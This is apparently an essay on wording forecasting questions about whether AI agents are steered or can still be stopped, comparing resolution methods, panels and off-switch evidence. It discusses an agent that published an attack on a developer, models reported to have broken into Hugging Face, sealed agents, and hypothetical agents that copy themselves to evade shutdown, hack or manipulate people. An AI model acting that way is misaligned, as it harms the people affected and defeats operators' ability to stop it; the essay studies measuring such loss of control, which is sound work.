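A single agent with a working off switch would be very unlikely to reach the threshold of a million deaths. To do so in eight hours, it would have to kill 125,000 people an hour. But the Manifold question adds together deaths from different AI systems within 365 days, so a thousand incidents with a thousand deaths each would be enough, even if someone ended each one by switching off the agent. By the hundredth incident, though, the operators could hardly claim not to have known the risk, and the question might exclude all later deaths.

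## Wording a question so that abdication and loss resolve separately

A forecasting question could include the capacity test in its resolution criteria. The resolver would then know what "control" means, but often couldn't find out whether anyone had it, because the test depends on what would have happened if somebody had tried to stop the agent, and usually nobody tries. An operator who could end an agent in a minute looks the same from outside as one who lost the password months ago if neither of them tries to stop it.

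Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) describe a milder form of this problem in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*. To resolve a question NO, a resolver often has to establish that something did not happen. This is easy for an American attack on Greenland, because everyone would hear about it, but hard for the addition of a few names to a sanctions list. A patient resolver can at least check the sanctions list, whereas there is no list of operators who could have stopped their agents.

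Metaculus warns against questions that have no clear way to resolve NO, because the only realistic results are YES and cancellation. "Will there be an agent that nobody can stop?" is such a question, because strictly a resolver could answer NO only after showing, for every agent in the world, that somebody could stop it.

### Requiring an attempt to stop the agent

One remedy is to count only real attempts to stop an agent. The closest existing example comes from *Conditional Trees*, a 2024 study from the Forecasting Research Institute. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues asked 21 AI experts and three unusually accurate forecasters which events would change their minds about the risk of human extinction from AI, then turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions.

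One of these resolves YES if, by 2050, developers try to disable or destroy an AI system that they created and that cost at least $5 million to develop. They may do so by choice or because a regulator forces them to. The system must first have done at least one of these things autonomously:

- requisitioned a large amount of computing power
- opened or taken over a bank account or crypto wallet
- tried to manipulate people into acting on its behalf
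- infiltrated the control system of infrastructure or a factory
- acquired, seized or interfered with weapons
- taken steps to spread itself, or to get around its developers' or users' attempts to restrain it
- engaged in hacking

The attempt does not have to fail, so the question would resolve YES if a company switched off a hacking model in ten seconds, even though nobody had lost the ability to stop it. Manifold's *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down due to exhibiting* has nearly the same criteria, but also requires credible sources to report the attempt. Traders put the chance at 66%.

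OpenAI may already have met these criteria in July 2026, when it began stopping its test runs after its models broke into Hugging Face. The models almost certainly cost more than $5 million. But a resolver would have to decide whether ending a test run disables an AI system or only one use of it, since OpenAI could presumably have run the same models again the next day.

A question about loss of control could require that someone tries to stop the agent and fails, so that it is still acting a week later. A resolver could observe this, but the question would miss every unstoppable agent that nobody tries to stop. If 50 unstoppable agents were running and people tried to stop one of them, only that one would count. More would count if people were more likely to try after an agent did damage, but the warning would then come late. A company that tried and failed would also have reasons to keep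 quiet about it.

### Looking for signs of an off switch

A resolver could instead check whether the agent has an identified operator, whether the operator's credentials still work, and whether the host is known. These checks take fairly little effort, and nobody has to try to stop the agent. But they are only indirect evidence that it can be stopped, because an agent that would copy itself elsewhere at the first sign of a shutdown could pass all three.

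MJ Rathbun would have failed all three in the days after its attack on Scott Shambaugh. The Decoder reported at the time that it was unclear whether anyone was behind the agent. A resolver who relied on these signs would have concluded that nobody could stop it, although its operator could apparently have done so within minutes. The signs partly measure how much outsiders know about an agent, and outsiders may not know that its operator can reliably shut it down.

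Monitoring from public sources could help a resolver. Bollinger and colleagues list 12 kinds of trace that an agent or its operator might leave, and rate how feasible each is to collect and how much it would reveal. They rate network traffic between an agent and the companies that run AI models for customers as high-value. A resolver could also use this traffic to identify a company able to cut the agent off. Signs that an agent is copying itself are just as valuable, because they suggest that one off switch may not be enough, but they are hard to collect unless a regulator provides access. Activity at all hours, like MJ Rathbun's, is low-value because it is easy to imitate.

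Conversations with AI systems that users have posted online rate highly on both counts. The Loss of Control Observatory, a project of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, has used them to document hundreds of incidents. If a user tells an agent to stop and it carries on, the conversation could be good evidence of a failed attempt to stop it.

Bollinger and colleagues do not think that anyone can detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence from public sources alone. Many of the most useful records, such as logs of calls to a model, belong to companies. An agent running entirely on its operator's hardware leaves less for outsiders to see. They also had no confirmed case of loss of control to test their methods on when they published in June 2026. Most of the traces they list are better evidence of what an agent did than of what its operator could have done.

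### Asking a panel

Another approach is to let experts judge what would have happened. *AI safety forecasting questions*, a list that Sempere and colleagues wrote for the funder Open Philanthropy, relies on a "resolution council" for many questions that have no obvious source for an answer. One such question asks for the council's best estimate of how much the Chinese government will spend on training AI models. Metaculus also uses resolution councils, which can consist of a single person, for questions it thinks could be among its most important 1%.

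Somebody in China could add up the country's spending even if it is secret, but it may be that nobody, including the operator, knows whether an operator could have stopped an agent. Sempere and colleagues see a similar limit in a question about how much extinction risk a larger training run would bring. They say having a council resolve it rather defeats the point, because the council would not necessarily know more than the forecasters. Forecasters would then be predicting the opinion of people as uncertain as they are.

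Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If three judges each have an independent 80% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. But if all three rely on the same false, anonymous statement by an operator, they will probably all be wrong. When Bosse and colleagues used several AI models to resolve questions, voting reduced errors but could not remove the ones that the models shared.

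A panel also needs a precise question. Another question by McCaslin and colleagues resolves positively only if AI systems kill more than a million people and a panel finds that no one with "at least nominal control" over the relevant decisions intended this. An operator who has gone on holiday presumably still has nominal control, so the panel would have to decide what the operator intended, but not whether the operator could have prevented the deaths.

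A panel could learn more if it had the power to order drills, in which the operator stops the agent at an unannounced time and then restarts it. The panel could then observe whether the operator can stop the agent, instead of speculating or waiting for a disaster. However, one success would prove little. To be 95% confident that at least 95% of attempts would work, the panel would need to see 59 successes in a row, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. The operators most willing to take part would also probably be the ones who least needed checking.

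### How often questions fail to resolve

Metaculus resolves a question as "Ambiguous" when the facts are unclear, and annuls it when the facts are clear but the question's wording isn't. It doesn't score the question in either case. A question that never defines "control" risks annulment. Including the capacity test in the question reduces that risk, but the question may still resolve as Ambiguous if forecasters can't find out the answer.

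Bosse and colleagues put Metaculus's historical annulment rate at about 8%. They estimate that about 4% of the questions their system wrote need annulling, with a 95% interval from 1.1% to 8.4%. The estimate comes from a forecaster who checked 100 of the system's 1,499 questions and thought three needed annulling. All three depended on data that turned out to be unavailable, in one case because a US government shutdown had stopped its collection.

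These rates are probably too optimistic for questions about control. The system drafted 14,073 questions and kept about 11% of them after removing duplicates and any that seemed ambiguous or hard to resolve. Someone who wants to know about control over AI agents can't drop the subject just because it is hard to word. The remaining questions were mostly about subjects such as regulation, markets, diplomacy and the weather. Bosse and colleagues sorted them into 12 topics, none of which was AI.

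Question authors on Manifold can also resolve a question to a probability, which Manifold's *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* recommends for ambiguous outcomes. Suppose the question was whether MJ Rathbun published its attack without its operator's involvement. A resolver could settle it at 75%, the probability Shambaugh gave, and each YES share would pay 75 cents on the dollar. This seems fairer than forcing a YES or NO, but it depends on the accuracy of the estimate, which comes from the agent's victim.

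### A pair of model questions

A better approach is to ask separately whether anybody was steering the agent and whether its operator could have stopped it. If nobody was steering the agent but its operator could have stopped it, that usually indicates abdication. If the operator could not have stopped it, that indicates loss or surrender. A forecaster can then give a probability for each question without guessing which test the resolver will use.

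The question about stopping still concerns something that may never have happened, so it needs rules about evidence. The example questions below cover one named agent during one named week, because some agents already run unsteered every night and it would be pointless to ask whether any will.

> Question A: During the test week, will the agent act on the public internet during a period of at least 24 hours in which nobody steers it?

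> Question B: At noon UTC on day two of the test week, will the agent's operator be unable to stop it?

| Variable | Question A | Question B |
|---|---|---|
| Party | The operator, or anyone the operator has asked to supervise the agent | The operator, or anyone who would act on the operator's instructions |
| Action | Reading the agent's output, then telling it to do something differently or refusing to approve an action | Ending the agent's loop and all its copies, so that it takes no further action |
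| Deadline | A gap of 24 hours between such interventions is enough for YES | Seven days from the operator's decision to stop it |
| Cost ceiling | None | $10,000, including harm to other people but not the operator's lost profit |
| Voluntary surrender | Still YES | Still YES, but the resolver records that it was voluntary |
| Default if evidence is missing | YES | NO |
| If there was no agent | Annul | Annul |

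For Question A, a correction counts whether or not it changes what the agent does. This standard is looser than the exercise test, but a resolver can read a message far more easily than work out its effect. "Respond how you want" does not count because it corrects nothing. Watching in silence does not count either, which is unfair to an attentive operator who has no reason to intervene, but a resolver usually cannot tell that operator from an absent one.

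A three-person panel, named before the question opens, settles both questions by majority 60 days after the test week ends. For Question B, it first looks for a real attempt to stop the agent during that week or the following 30 days. If the operator used a method that was already available on day two, the result decides the answer. If nobody tried, the panel considers the published code, the host's records and any proof that the operator could log in. It answers YES only if this evidence makes it more likely than not that an attempt would have failed.

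The two questions have different defaults because the available evidence differs. An operator who has been correcting an agent can easily produce the messages, so YES is a reasonable default for Question A if nobody does. For Question B, NO is the better guess because most agents probably have a working off switch. The drawback is that Question B will resolve NO when an anonymous operator has lost control but says nothing.

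### Applying the questions to MJ Rathbun and TEE_HEE

For MJ Rathbun, suppose the test week begins on the day of the attack. The agent ran for another six days, so its operator would have had to correct it at least six times to avoid a 24-hour gap. The operator reports only one correction, "you should act more professional". Question A therefore resolves YES, and probably would even if the operator had secretly ordered the attack, since one more instruction would still have left a gap of over 24 hours. The panel does not have to decide who was behind the attack, but its answer does not show whether the operator was directing the agent at the time.

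Question B resolves NO, because the agent's GitHub account became inactive after Shambaugh asked for a shutdown. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* also reports that the account is inactive, but it seems to rely on Shambaugh's blog, so it adds little independent confirmation. The answer remains NO without evidence that the agent kept running, although a trader who bet on YES could argue that an inactive account does not prove that the machine is off.

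The defaults would have given the same answers before the operator came forward, so the panel would not have needed the operator's statement. But if the panel found that a human had produced the attack without an agent, it would annul both questions.

Suppose the test week for TEE_HEE begins at its launch. Question A resolves YES if the agent ran as planned, because its makers could not correct the sealed program. OpenRouter might have been able to influence the agent, but the makers had not asked OpenRouter to supervise it. Question B resolves NO because, as Nous Research acknowledges, the makers could cut the power.

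Traders could still dispute the cost of stopping TEE_HEE. Suppose admirers had sent $50,000 to its wallet, and cutting power to the machine would have erased the only key. A trader could argue that stopping the agent would have cost more than the $10,000 ceiling. The panel would have to decide whether the lost money was harm to other people, and the criteria do not specify whose money it was. A question writer who expects an agent to hold money should settle that in advance.

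The two questions have the same answers for both agents, although TEE_HEE's makers had given up the ability to steer it and MJ Rathbun's operator had not. Capturing this difference requires another question, with "unable to stop it" changed to "unable to change what it does".

Question B also works better for surrender than for unnoticed loss. If TEE_HEE's makers had put it on sealed machines in a dozen countries with no off switch, and published the code to prove it, the panel could confidently answer YES. The invented agent that copies itself is harder to judge. On day 45 the correct answer is YES, but the panel could work this out only if it knew how many copies existed and how quickly the operator could delete them. If the operator never returned, probably nobody would know either number, and the question would wrongly resolve NO by default.

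### Whether detailed questions are too narrow

People who care about AI escaping human control may not care whether one operator could stop one agent within seven days for $10,000. The psychologist Philip Tetlock calls this the "rigor-relevance trade-off". The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum discusses it in connection with its forecasts of mass atrocities. The museum asked about surrenders in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo when it wanted to know whether the conflict there was easing. It defended the choice by arguing that fuzzy questions may be more relevant but are often less useful.

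Writing precise questions also takes work. In *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant argues that if every question had to be as precise as those on Metaculus, many people would not bother to ask any. McCaslin and colleagues had research staff to write their questions but still left some of the experts' ideas unfinished. One was an AI system that founds and runs a major company with no humans involved, which would have made a good question about unsteered operation.

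Some evidence suggests that detailed questions can still be informative. McCaslin and colleagues asked eight highly skilled forecasters how much the answer to each question would change their estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI. A question scored well if its answer could change that estimate a lot and the forecaster was unsure of the answer. For events up to 2030, the study's new questions were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms. The question about developers disabling a power-seeking system, which runs to 2050, scored 1.59% of the maximum possible, compared with 0.28% for the best of the popular questions.

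This does not show that detail made the questions better, because eight forecasters is a small sample and most of the difference may come from basing the new questions on what experts said would change their minds. But detail did not make the questions useless, since the highest score, 6.34%, went to the question about a million deaths, which has three separate conditions, two of them judged by panels of experts.

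The model questions would probably work badly for a single agent, because forecasters would already be fairly sure of both answers. They would be more useful for a large group of agents chosen by a fixed rule, such as the first 50 agents in the AI Incident Database in 2027. A forecaster who gives each agent a 4% chance of being unstoppable expects Question B to resolve YES for two of them. If that 4% is right and the cases are independent, the chance of six or more is about 1.4%. Six YES resolutions would be good evidence that unstoppable agents are more common than the forecaster thought. The cases may not be independent, though, because many agents run on the same software, and a single flaw in OpenClaw could account for all six.
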